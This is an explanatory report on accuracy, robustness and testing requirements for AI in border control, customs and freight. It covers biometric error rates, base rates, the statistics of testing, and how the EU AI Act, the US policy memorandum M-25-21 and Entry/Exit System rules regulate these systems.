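# Safety and robustness requirements for AI in border control, customs and freight logistics

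## Where the systems are used and how their errors are measured

Border agencies, customs services and freight operators use machine learning to compare faces, read X-ray images, pick shipments for inspection, score travellers and steer vehicles. Machine learning software learns its behaviour from example data instead of following rules written by a programmer. It usually produces a score, such as how alike two faces are, how much a shape in a bag resembles a pistol, or how closely a customs declaration resembles past fraud. A safety or robustness requirement limits how often such a system may be wrong and specifies the conditions in which it must keep working and the attacks it must withstand. Checking the requirement depends on a few measures and some simple arithmetic, most of which predate the current wave of AI.

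### People, goods and vehicles

Systems that process travellers mainly recognise faces. Face verification compares a live face with one claimed identity, such as the photograph in a passport (one-to-one). Face identification searches for a face in a gallery of many people, such as earlier visa applicants or the passengers on a flight (one-to-many). Other systems score travellers for risk from their records. If a gate fails to recognise the rightful holder of a passport, that traveller waits for an officer and may fare worse. eu-LISA's *Independent Evaluation of Biometric Technology in the EU*, a policy brief from the agency that runs the EU's border databases, lists denied entry among the possible results of decisions that officials base on biometric output. If the gate accepts an impostor, the impostor gains and the state carries the risk. In a search, a missed match can benefit the person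 being checked. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), a set of slides from the US standards institute that tests face recognition algorithms, gives the example of someone who was refused a visa and applies again under another name. A false match in a search can harm a bystander who resembles someone in the gallery. At aircraft boarding, it can let a stowaway on or send a passenger who walked to the wrong gate to the wrong country.

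For goods, the systems look for contraband in scanner images and select consignments for inspection. The World Customs Organization's *The Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Customs* (2025), which a consultant wrote and which does not represent the organisation's official view, describes neural networks that analyse past shipments for signs of smuggling, fraud or misdeclaration, and others that trace suspicious relationships among trading firms. Both typically need large amounts of labelled data, meaning past cases with a known outcome. A miss can harm people far from the scanner, such as passengers on an aircraft or residents of a town where drugs arrive, or it can cost the treasury unpaid duty. A false alarm leads to a bag search for a passenger or a delay for an importer, which is a serious problem for perishable cargo such as fish. It also takes up time the inspector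 could spend on another container.

Driverless trucks, yard tractors and warehouse robots use machine learning mainly to detect things around them, such as lanes, containers and dock workers. Failing to detect a person can lead to a death, while detecting an obstacle that isn't there makes the vehicle brake unnecessarily, which causes delay and may endanger whoever is driving behind. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) argues that perception systems built with machine learning will never be perfect and that designers have to plan for their mistakes. For example, a vehicle that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead should slow down and move closer until it can. Slowing down in that case is a safety function, meaning one intended to prevent or reduce harm to people or property.

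### Reliable, robust, secure, available

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework that the institute is now revising, takes its definitions from international standards. A reliable system performs as required, without failure, for a stated time and under stated conditions. A robust system maintains that performance when circumstances vary. A secure system maintains its confidentiality, integrity and availability through mechanisms that prevent unauthorised access and use. Availability means that the system is accessible and working when people need it. NIST treats availability as part of security, but it should also be considered separately because a power cut can make a system unavailable without any attack.

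An imaginary passport gate shows how reliability, robustness and security differ. For six months in a windowless arrivals hall, the gate consistently recognises 99 of every 100 rightful passport holders, so it is reliable. The airport then moves it next to a west-facing window, and it starts to turn away one traveller in six when the afternoon sun falls across their faces, because it was never robust to changes in light. Engineers fit a hood and retrain the software, and the gate now works in any light. It is still insecure, because it opens for a man whose passport carries a morph, a photograph blended from two people's faces so that both may match it. The airport adds a morph detector, which makes the gate reasonably secure, but then the link to the passport database fails and the gate lets nobody through. The airport now has to rely on its fallback, the procedure for times when the automated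 system is unavailable or not trusted. Travellers will get through slowly if the airport has kept enough officers and booths, but they will be stuck in a queue if it has cut them because the gates worked so well.

### How a score becomes an error

A face recognition system turns each photograph into a list of numbers and compares two such lists to produce a similarity score. The operator sets a threshold, and any score at or above it counts as a match. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between photographs of different people that the system wrongly accepts as matches. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons between photographs of the same person that it wrongly rejects.

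Suppose a tester runs 1,000 pairs of photographs of the same person and 1,000 pairs of different people (the figures are invented). With the threshold at 60, ten same-person pairs score below it and 40 different-person pairs reach it, so the false non-match rate (FNMR) is 1% and the false match rate (FMR) is 4%. If the tester raises the threshold to 80 with the same algorithm, 50 same-person pairs score below it and two different-person pairs reach it, so the FNMR rises to 5% and the FMR falls to 0.2%. A vendor who quotes only one rate tells the buyer very little, because anyone can lower one rate by moving the threshold and letting the other rise. Lowering both rates requires a better algorithm or better photographs.

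Developers score matches on different scales, such as 0 to 1, 0 to 100 or 300 to 10,000. NIST warns that a score is not a probability, so 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance that two faces belong to the same person. It also warns that thresholds often change between versions of an algorithm. A software update can therefore change both error rates even if the threshold setting stays the same. A requirement should specify error rates for a named version, and the threshold should be set to meet them.

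One threshold can also produce different error rates for different groups of people, because a system normally cannot adjust to the person in front of the camera. In NIST's slides, one algorithm's false positives in a search were about 200 times as frequent for women born in East Asia as for women born in Eastern Europe. For another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of the East European women. The test gallery held 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 East European women, which gave the first group more chances of a false match. This explains part of the gap, perhaps a factor of three or four, but not the full factor of 200.

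FMR and FNMR describe single comparisons. A traveller at a gate may be allowed several attempts in one transaction, and ISO/IEC's *Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), the international standard for such tests, calls the error rates for whole transactions the false accept rate and the false reject rate. If attempts are independent, an FMR of 0.05% gives an impostor close to a 0.15% chance of being accepted within three attempts, and an FNMR of 5% gives a genuine traveller about a 0.01% chance of being rejected all three times. The second figure is unreliable because a traveller whose face has changed since the passport photograph will probably fail every attempt. Two other rates measure failures that occur before any comparison. The failure-to-enrol rate is the share of people for whom the system cannot create a usable reference, and the failure-to-acquire rate is the share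 of attempts in which it gets no usable image.

A search is harder than a one-to-one check because the system must give low scores to every wrong person in the gallery. If each comparison has a false match rate *f* and the gallery holds *N* people, the chance of at least one false match is roughly 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*, again assuming independence. With *f* at one in a million, the chance of a false match per search is 0.1% for a gallery of 1,000 and 63% for a gallery of a million.

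| Rate | Cases in the count | What the rate measures |
|---|---|---|
| False match rate (FMR) | Comparisons of two different people | Share that the system accepts |
| False non-match rate (FNMR) | Comparisons of two images of one person | Share that the system rejects |
| False accept rate (FAR) | Whole transactions with a false claim of identity | Share that the system accepts |
| False reject rate (FRR) | Whole transactions with a true claim | Share that the system rejects |
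| False-positive identification rate (FPIR) | Searches for people who are not in the gallery | Share that return somebody anyway |
| False-negative identification rate (FNIR) | Searches for people who are in the gallery | Share that do not return the right entry |
| Detection rate | Real threats | Share that the system flags |
| False alarm rate | Harmless items | Share that the system flags |

The last two rows apply to bags, containers, declarations and obstacles in the road. These systems work in the same way, by comparing a score with a threshold, and setting the threshold to miss fewer threats means stopping more harmless things.

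### Why most alarms are false

An error rate is the chance that a system is wrong when a threat is present, or when one is absent. When an alarm goes off, a checkpoint officer needs to know how likely it is to be right. That also depends on the base rate, which is how common the threat is.

If a detector with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate screens a million bags, ten of which contain a weapon, it flags nine or ten of the weapons and almost 50,000 other bags. Staff have to open all the flagged bags, and only about one alarm in 5,300 is real. Raising the detection rate to 100% finds an extra half a weapon on average and doesn't change the number of false alarms. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% reduces false alarms to about 1,000, so around one alarm in a hundred is real. Overall accuracy is no guide here, because a detector that never raises an alarm classifies 99.999%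 of the bags correctly.

A rate of ten in a million is realistic. The US Transportation Security Administration screens the country's air passengers, and TSA (2025) reported 6,678 firearms at its checkpoints in 2024 among more than 904 million people, or 7.4 per million. This counts only the guns that screeners found, so the true rate is higher by an unknown amount, and screeners also look for many other items. In its review of 2024, TSA (2025) counted over 2 billion carry-on items. At that volume, a 5% false alarm rate would mean about 100 million bag searches a year, or about 270,000 a day.

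The same detector produces a larger share of correct alarms where the thing it looks for is more common. Suppose one customs declaration in ten were false, and the detector caught 95% of the false ones and wrongly flagged 5% of the true ones. Checking 1,000 declarations would then yield 95 correct alarms and 45 wrong ones, so about two alarms in three would be correct. To decide whether a system is usable, a buyer therefore needs an estimate of the base rate where the system will be used, as well as the detection and false alarm rates in the brochure.

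### How much testing a claim needs

A system that makes no errors in *n* trials probably still has a true error rate above zero. If that rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms of (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives a bound of about 3/*n* when *p* is small. *Biometric Testing Best Practices*, a 2002 guide, calls this the Rule of 3 and gives the example of 300 error-free trials, which support a claim that the error rate is 1% or less.

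To show that the false match rate is below 0.05%, or one in 2,000, a tester needs 3/0.0005 = 6,000 comparisons of different people without a false match. A single false match raises the number to about 9,500. A system that only just meets the requirement will nearly always fail this test, since it should produce about three errors in 6,000 comparisons. Even a system with a tenth of the permitted error rate has roughly a one-in-four chance of failing. Measuring the rate takes more comparisons than showing that it is below a limit. Under the guide's Rule of 30, a tester must observe at least 30 errors to be 90% confident that the true rate lies within 30% of the measured one, which takes about 60,000 comparisons at a rate of 0.05%. ISO/IEC's *Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2019), the draft of the current standard, still includes both rules in an annex.

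The same calculation applies outside biometrics. Showing that a scanner misses fewer than 5% of weapons requires testing it on about 60 weapons without a miss. At ten weapons per million bags, it would take six million bags of live traffic to encounter that many, and nobody would learn of the ones that got through, so testers have to plant weapons. A port operator needs three million kilometres of driving without an injury to show that a driverless tractor injures someone less than once per million kilometres.

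All of this assumes independent trials, but face comparisons seldom are independent. With 250 photographs of 50 people, a tester can form 30,625 pairs of different people, but the test still contains only 50 faces. If one of them happens to resemble many others, that person's presence adds a cluster of false matches. According to the 2002 guide, ten pairs of samples from each of a hundred people give less certainty than one pair from each of a thousand. Full independence would require that no two comparisons share a person, so 6,000 comparisons of different people would take 12,000 people.

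Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, simulated two algorithms with equal error rates on a dataset of 50 people with five images each, and computed confidence intervals in six ways. Three of the six, including the ordinary interval that treats every comparison as independent, could lead a tester to conclude wrongly that one algorithm was worse than the other. Very low error rates cause a separate problem. When a test records no errors, the textbook formula gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that the system is certain to be perfect. Only one of the methods they compared handled both problems, a variant of the Wilson interval with its variance adjusted for faces that appear in more than one comparison. Testers can still reuse faces. According to the 2002 guide, comparing everybody with everybody extracts more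 information from a given group of volunteers than using each person once. But it is a mistake to put the number of pairs into the 3/*n* formula as if it were the number of independent trials.

### When the test data and the world part ways

The bound also assumes that the trials resemble the cases to come. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build or test a model and the data it receives in use, and the National Academies trace it to three causes. The training data may have gaps, so that a system trained on clear photographs of stop signs recognises them less reliably in harsh conditions. Developers may have trained the model on simulations because dangerous cases are too rare to film, and the simulations differ from real conditions. Or the mix of cases may change, so that a model that did well overall by sacrificing accuracy on rare cases gets worse once those cases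 become common, as happens when a hospital with different patients starts using a medical imaging system. At a border, the data can shift because of a new camera, a holiday season that brings different travellers, or a tariff that changes what is worth smuggling. Models can also learn the wrong cue. For example, one system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background.

An adversarial input is an object, image or record designed to make a model err. Researchers have fooled vision systems in the physical world with stickers. The National Academies reported in 2025 that the field had not got much beyond 70% accuracy on RobustBench, a standard benchmark for resistance to adversarial inputs. Mathematical methods can certify a network only against narrow classes of attack, such as pixel changes below a fixed size, and they do not scale to large networks, so verification relies on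 testing.

Testing for attacks differs from measuring an error rate, because an error rate is an average over cases that arise on their own, while an attacker searches for one case that works and then reuses it. In biometric tests, the false match rate is measured with "zero-effort" impostors, who present their own face against someone else's record. The ISO/IEC standard excludes deliberate subversion from its scope, including presentation attacks, in which someone shows the sensor a false biometric such as a mask, a print or a screen. A gate with an excellent false match rate may therefore still open for anyone with a good mask.

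### Three kinds of evaluation

The ISO/IEC standard distinguishes tests by how much of the real setting they include. A technology evaluation runs one or more algorithms on stored samples. A scenario evaluation tests a whole system, including the camera, with volunteers in a prototype or simulated application. An operational evaluation measures a system where it is actually used, with its actual users.

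Technology evaluations are easy to repeat and compare vendors on identical data, so they are useful for procurement, but they leave out the hardware and the people. Patrick Grother of NIST said the institute's study of face recognition at airports did not address the type of camera. The study offered guidance for further tests that an airline or immigration authority could run on site with its own equipment. Results on site may differ greatly from those in the evaluation. In *Fundamental Issues in Biometric Performance Testing*, Wayman, Possolo and Mansfield return to a question that an American biometrics group asked in 1994: why does performance in the field differ from performance in the laboratory, "often by orders of magnitude"?

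Operational evaluation tests a system in real use, but at a working border the tester has little control over who turns up or how they behave. False rejections show up in the queue, but most false acceptances stay hidden because nothing records the error when the gate accepts an impostor. Scenario tests avoid this problem because the organisers know who every volunteer is, though the volunteers may not resemble travellers such as tired families off a night flight. No single kind of test is sufficient. Technology evaluation is the easiest for outsiders to carry out, but it is the furthest from conditions at the gate. eu-LISA confines its brief to technology evaluation partly because an independent body can run one on existing data but cannot regularly take over an airport.

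According to eu-LISA, test data can predict performance at a border only if they match the operational data in image quality, demographics, capture setup and environment. The agency still recommends real data over synthetic data for measuring accuracy. EU authorities mostly rely on results from NIST, whose tests follow the needs of American agencies. eu-LISA therefore argues for a European testing platform, though it has some stake in the outcome, since one of its options would build the test dataset from records it already holds. Its criticism of vendors' own tests is valid regardless, because a buyer who does not know the dataset or the protocol cannot interpret the result.

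### Certificates and assurance cases

An evaluation measures how well a system performs under defined conditions and produces a report. Certification is a formal decision by an accredited third party that the system meets a fixed standard or rule, and the resulting certificate may carry legal weight. Certificates are usually limited in time and tied to a particular version and particular data. This is a serious restriction for machine learning, because developers retrain models and operators change cameras and thresholds, and after any of these changes the certificate may no longer describe the system in use. A certificate also shows only that a product meets the standard, and a biometric performance standard may leave security, availability and safety to other tests.

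An assurance case combines the separate pieces of evidence into a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe or secure for a stated use. The National Academies cite UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that now extends to trucks, which requires evidence for every safety claim and reasoning that connects the two. For the passport gate, the top claim might be that at this airport, with this software version, the gate wrongly accepts fewer than one impostor in 2,000 and that travellers can still cross when it fails. Four narrower claims would support it, each with its own evidence. A technology evaluation, with intervals that allow for repeated faces, would show that the false match rate is low enough. A scenario test, followed by monitoring on site, would show that the rate holds in this hall and this light. A separate attack test would show that the gate resists masks and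 morphs, and a drill on a busy day would show that officers can process the queue by hand. A reviewer can check each claim separately and refuse the top claim if, for example, the only evidence that the gate resists masks and morphs is a letter from the vendor.

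## What EU and US rules require

The EU's AI Act and the US government's policy on "high-impact" AI both require evidence that certain border systems work, but neither sets a maximum error rate. The AI Act is a 2024 law that binds companies and public authorities across the EU. The US policy is a memorandum from the White House budget office to federal agencies. Both sort systems into categories, so two systems that run nearly the same software can have very different obligations.

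### Which border systems are high-risk

Most of the AI Act's technical requirements apply only to high-risk AI systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift, or because its intended purpose is listed in Annex III. Point 7 of that annex lists four uses of AI by public authorities or EU bodies in migration, asylum and border control. A system's intended purpose is the one its provider specifies. A provider is the company or authority that develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name.

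The AI Act Service Desk's *Migration, asylum and border control management*, a page on the European Commission's help site, gives examples for each use.

| Use in point 7 | Example inside | Example outside |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Polygraphs and similar tools | Software that analyses a traveller's answers and behaviour in an interview and gives the officer a credibility indicator | Software that only transcribes or translates the interview |
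| (b) Assessing the security, migration or health risk that a person poses | A score, based on travel patterns and watch-list matches, that sends a traveller to a second check | Forecasts of migration flows that identify nobody |
| (c) Helping to examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits | Speech analysis that suggests an applicant's region of origin | A chatbot that answers applicants' questions and books appointments |
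| (d) Detecting, recognising or identifying people, except the verification of travel documents | A surveillance tower that detects people near the border and alerts a patrol | Software that estimates crowd size to balance queues |

A system on the list can be exempt from the high-risk category if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and does not profile people. Software that highlights literal differences between an asylum seeker's two statements qualifies for this exemption, but not if it labels a difference as a credibility concern. Splitting a system into harmless parts does not exempt it. If one module calculates overstay rates by route and a simple rules engine applies them to named travellers, the Service Desk treats the combination as high-risk.

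Software that checks travel documents for morphs, odd inks or invalid chips can be high-risk or not, depending on how it is used. Use (d) excludes it, but use (c) covers it when it helps decide whether someone is eligible for a visa. A morph detector may therefore need to meet the high-risk requirements at a consulate but not at an airport gate, even though a missed morph at the gate can let an impostor into the country.

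It is less clear whether one-to-one face verification is high-risk. Point 1 of Annex III, which covers biometrics in any sector, excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be. Point 7 has no such exclusion, and the Service Desk gives no example of a gate that compares a traveller's face with a passport photograph. A manufacturer can argue that such a gate identifies nobody, because the Act defines verification separately from identification. The counter-argument is that "recognising" is a broader word, and that legislators who excluded verification in point 1 could have excluded it in point 7 too. A cautious buyer would write the high-risk requirements into the contract until the Commission or a court settles the question. A gate that also searches a database is easier to classify, because the Service Desk says use (d) includes live facial recognition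 that returns identity hits from connected systems.

Customs targeting of goods falls outside point 7, which concerns people. The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, also exclude AI for customs authorities' administrative proceedings from the separate law enforcement category. The Service Desk gives no example about goods, but it treats vehicles similarly. Software that sends lorries with unusually long journeys for a technical inspection falls outside point 7, even if guards then routinely check the passengers. The software is covered if it produces an alert about a named traveller, as is software that detects people hidden in vehicles. A port could therefore run two models on the same X-ray image, one to detect cocaine and one to detect hidden migrants, and only the second would be high-risk under point 7. Machinery and airport security equipment come under separate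 product laws.

These examples don't settle the law. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May 2026, are still a draft. Their general part, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), says the guidelines are non-binding and leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice. *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year.

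### Article 15, clause by clause

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, compared the article with machine learning research and found that several of its central terms are undefined. "Consistent" could mean that an error rate varies little over time, but the Act does not specify how much variation is acceptable or over what period. For example, a passport gate that fails in afternoon sunlight might still have a steady monthly error rate.

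The provider must declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. An annex on technical documentation also requires the provider to report accuracy both overall and for the specific groups of people on whom the system will be used. But the provider chooses the metric, and could pick overall accuracy even where threats are so rare that the figure is almost uninformative. Researchers usually measure robustness by comparing a model's accuracy on ordinary test data with its accuracy on disturbed data, so the choice of metric also affects how robust a model looks, as Nolte and colleagues point out. For example, poor light might greatly increase a gate's false non-match rate (FNMR) but leave its false match rate (FMR) almost unchanged, so a provider that reported only the FMR would make the gate look robust.

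The next clause requires a system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether they arise inside it or in its surroundings. The provider must take both technical and organisational measures to achieve this. These may include redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans, but the provider is free to choose another method. Even a good backup plan from the provider does not guarantee that an airport will keep enough officers to run the manual booths.

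Nolte and colleagues read the article as requiring an assessment of each component and then of the whole system. Machine learning researchers mostly test models in isolation, so their results would cover only part of what a border authority needs.

A separate clause requires providers of systems that keep learning after they go into use to eliminate or reduce the risk of feedback loops as far as possible. Suppose a system scores visa applicants for overstay risk and officers investigate only those with high scores. The investigations will find offenders only in the groups that the system already scores highly. If it learns from those results, its scores for these groups can rise even if they overstay no more often than anyone else. The clause does not mention models that stay fixed between updates, although their outputs can also change the data they later receive. Nolte and colleagues argue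 that the general accuracy requirement may cover these cases.

The cybersecurity clause requires resilience against outsiders who try to change a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider must include measures against:

- data poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates the training data;
- model poisoning, which targets pre-trained components;
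- adversarial inputs;
- attacks on confidentiality, which extract information about the model or its training data;
- "model flaws", a term with no established meaning in machine learning.

A morphed passport photograph fits the description of an adversarial input, but the article specifies no test for resistance to morphs and sets no maximum success rate for attacks.

Nolte and colleagues compare the two clauses and conclude that the Act is slightly stricter about accidents than about attacks. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to faults but only "resilient" to attackers, perhaps because a provider has more control over faults. This is a poor fit for border control, where smugglers and impostors deliberately look for weaknesses. The appropriate level of resilience also depends on the generally acknowledged state of the art, and the Act accepts some residual risk. Defences against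 adversarial inputs are still weak, so a provider could match the state of the art and still deliver a model that a determined attacker can fool.

The paper is a legal analysis and has no data from companies that have tried to comply. Some of the vagueness is deliberate, because EU product laws usually state general requirements and leave the details to technical standards. The standards for Article 15 are late.

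### The missing standards

Authorities presume that a system that follows a harmonised standard meets the corresponding part of the law, a legal benefit for providers called presumption of conformity. Two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write the standards at the European Commission's request. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission then checks each standard against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption applies only after that citation.

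According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that the two bodies will skip the final formal vote if the enquiry stage, at which national members comment on a draft, has a positive outcome. They will deal with the comments in the next version. This saves time, but a first edition could be published with faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

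So far one standard has completed the process. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the publication of a standard on quality management systems, the internal procedures a provider uses to control its work. It became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) notes that it gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17, on quality management. A provider can therefore use a harmonised standard to show that its procedures comply, but not yet to show that its system is accurate or secure.

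The drafts that matter most for Article 15 are at different stages:

- **Accuracy and robustness.** The comment period on prEN 18229-2 closed on 6 January 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute's record, ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025* (2025).
- **Cybersecurity.** The catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* shows that the draft went to enquiry on 7 May 2026, with publication planned for January 2027.

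Neither draft deals specifically with borders, so even a finished standard may leave a border authority to decide how many impostors a gate can let through. The Entry/Exit System is an exception because separate EU rules set numerical accuracy targets for it.

Outsiders also have an interest in how the committees draft the standards, because the committees are defining terms that legislators left open. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman's office announced that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho had asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

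### Who checks, and who can see the results

For the four uses in point 7, Article 43 requires the provider to assess its own system. The provider reviews its quality management and technical documentation, signs a declaration that the system complies, and puts it on the market without review by an outside examiner. Self-assessment is the weakest form of evidence for a buyer who cannot see the test data.

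The rules are stricter for the biometric systems in point 1. Providers may assess these systems themselves only if they have applied harmonised standards or official common specifications that cover the requirements. Otherwise they need a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a national authority. If an immigration, asylum or law enforcement authority or an EU body will use the system, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, lists only three types of Annex III system that notified bodies can be designated to assess: remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition.

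"Remote" here means identifying people without their active involvement, typically from a distance. Cameras that compare everyone in an arrivals hall with a watch list fit this definition. A booth that photographs a cooperating traveller and searches a database probably doesn't, so its manufacturer would carry out the assessment alone, even though a false match may do as much harm.

Once a system is in use, national market surveillance authorities supervise it. For border systems, these are data protection authorities or bodies with equivalent independence, while the European Data Protection Supervisor oversees systems used by EU bodies. They can inspect documentation and, under certain conditions, source code. If an immigration authority has built its own system, the documentation stays on the authority's premises, where the supervisor's security-cleared staff must be able to consult it.

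The AI Act creates an EU database of high-risk systems, but the public will not be able to see the entries for migration, asylum and border control. These go into a secure section that only the Commission and the relevant supervisors can open. They also leave out the instructions for use, where the provider must declare the system's accuracy. Secrecy is partly justified, since details of a system's weak points would help smugglers. But an overall error rate would help them less, and without it researchers and travellers' lawyers cannot check whether a system performs as claimed.

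Under Article 14, on human oversight, an organisation using a remote biometric identification system may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. In those cases, one officer can confirm a match alone. The argument for the exception is that an officer at a busy crossing may have no colleague available. But searches of large galleries can produce many false matches, and a second check is one of the few protections for a traveller who resembles someone on a watch list.

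### The new dates and the case against them

The high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the 2026 amendment moved this to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, including those used at borders. Its recitals cite late standards, delays in setting up national authorities, and the unjustified increase in costs that keeping the original date would have caused. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates are fixed and do not depend on whether the standards are ready.

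If a system was on the market or in service before 2 December 2027, the Act generally applies to it only after a significant change in its design. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. One early unit is enough to cover a whole product line, so a manufacturer that installs a single gate in November 2027 can keep selling the same model under the old conditions as long as the design stays the same.

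AI components of the EU's large databases have until 31 December 2030 to comply if they entered service before 2 August 2027. These databases include the Entry/Exit System, the Visa Information System and the Schengen Information System, which holds alerts on people and objects. The amendment did not change this deadline, so some of the systems that process the most travellers will be among the last to comply.

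In January 2026, the European Data Protection Supervisor and the board of national data protection authorities issued a joint opinion objecting to the delay. They argued that AI was changing quickly and asked legislators to keep the original timetable for some duties, such as transparency, and to shorten the delay for the rest. European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, called the Commission's wider package of digital reforms a major rollback of protections.

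The case for the delay is mixed for point 7 systems. Providers lack an agreed method for showing that a system is accurate and robust, and some national supervisors were not ready. However, these providers assess themselves with or without a standard, and they could have measured error rates and published the test conditions. As a side effect, the delay gives public authorities 16 more months to put a system into service and have it count as existing. The amendment kept the deadline of 2 August 2030 for their existing systems, so an authority that buys a traveller-scoring system in that period can run it until then before the Act's high-risk requirements apply, unless its design changes significantly.

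### The American approach

US federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. It classifies AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. The memorandum also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including risk assessments of foreigners seeking to enter the country. An agency's chief AI officer can decide in writing that a listed use does not meet the definition. Unlike Annex III, the general definition does not distinguish between people and goods, so a cargo system could qualify if its output was a principal basis for an action that affected safety. National security systems are exempt.

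The memorandum places the main duty on the agency that uses the system, whereas Article 15 applies to the provider. Before deployment, the agency must test the system in a way that reflects the results it expects in real use. If the vendor will not share its code, model or data, the agency must test another way, such as by running its own test cases through the system and examining the outputs. Such testing comes closer than a vendor's declaration to the operational evidence a border authority needs. But the memorandum sets no sample size or maximum error rate, so an agency could meet the requirement with a test too small to detect rare errors.

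The agency must also write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, the quality of its data and its possible effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not work on the system must review the assessment. Other requirements include continued monitoring, trained operators, human oversight with a suitable fail-safe, and a way for people to appeal decisions where appropriate. Agencies had until April 2026 to put these practices in place, and must stop using any high-impact system that does not comply.

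An agency's chief AI officer may waive one or more of the requirements after finding in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB, review it every year and publish a summary. The second ground is broad, and a border agency could invoke it whenever testing threatened to take a busy system out of service. The published summary is an important check because the officer works for the agency that wants to use the system.

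The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes the border, immigration and airport security agencies, publishes an inventory of its AI uses. Entries show whether a system is high-impact and whether steps such as testing, an impact assessment and monitoring are complete. The edition released in January 2026 listed Mobile Fortify, a face recognition app for officers in the field, as high-impact and deployed by Customs and Border Protection and Immigration and Customs Enforcement. The entry for Immigration and Customs Enforcement showed that its impact assessment was still in progress. The memorandum calls for that assessment before deployment, although the April deadline had not yet passed. In the EU, such an entry would be in the closed part of the register. Outsiders could see from the DHS inventory that the assessment was unfinished, but they cannot tell how often the app names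 the wrong person, because entries mainly record whether an agency has carried out each step.

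## Setting a face-matching threshold for the EU border

The Entry/Exit System (EES), the EU database that records non-EU travellers' border crossings, faces and fingerprints, has a numerical limit on its errors, which the AI Act lacks. The limit applies to the central matching service that eu-LISA runs. But before a traveller's face is first stored there, the country at the border should compare it with the passport photo, using its own software and a threshold it has to choose itself.

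### From photograph to decision

The camera at a gate or kiosk may capture a suitcase and part of the next person in the queue along with the traveller's face. Software finds the face, crops it and rotates it until the eyes are level. A neural network then turns the crop into a template, typically a list of a few hundred numbers. Developers train the network on many photographs of many people so that two images of the same person give similar lists. The software processes the reference image in the same way. At a passport gate, that image comes from the chip in the document.

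A common way to compare two templates *a* and *b* is cosine similarity:

*s* = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The score is 1 if the two lists point in exactly the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The gate compares this score with the threshold. *Face Recognition*, a set of NIST slides (Grother, 2026), describes the threshold as something the system's owner sets to implement a policy. The owner decides what share of impostors is tolerable, and that decision determines the threshold.

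To find the threshold, a tester compares many pairs of different people and sorts the scores. With a million pairs and a target false match rate (FMR) of 0.05%, the threshold is roughly the 500th highest score. It depends almost entirely on the few pairs who look most alike, so a test set with too many or too few lookalikes gives the wrong threshold, even if its average scores are realistic.

### The target for the central service

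*Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/329* requires a false non-match rate (FNMR) below 1% for faces and below 0.5% for fingerprints, both at a false match rate (FMR) of 0.05%. It sets no error-rate limit for searches by face alone, which only law enforcement may run. Border searches use fingerprints, with or without a face image.

Suppose 20,000 rightful travellers and one impostor pass through an airport in a day, each making one attempt. A system exactly at the limit would reject 200 of the rightful travellers and have a 99.95% chance of rejecting the impostor. Nearly every rejected traveller an officer checked would therefore be rightful. If 10,000 impostors tried, about five would get through.

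The decision also requires eu-LISA to check these figures at least monthly, using data from real border crossings. After a traveller's normal verification, the software compares the same sample with randomly chosen records of other people, so any match is false. This makes it possible to estimate the rate of false acceptances, which usually go unnoticed at a working border. The FNMR is less certain. The software counts a failed comparison as a false non-match when officers have confirmed the traveller's identity by other means, but according to the decision, some of these travellers may be undetected impostors.

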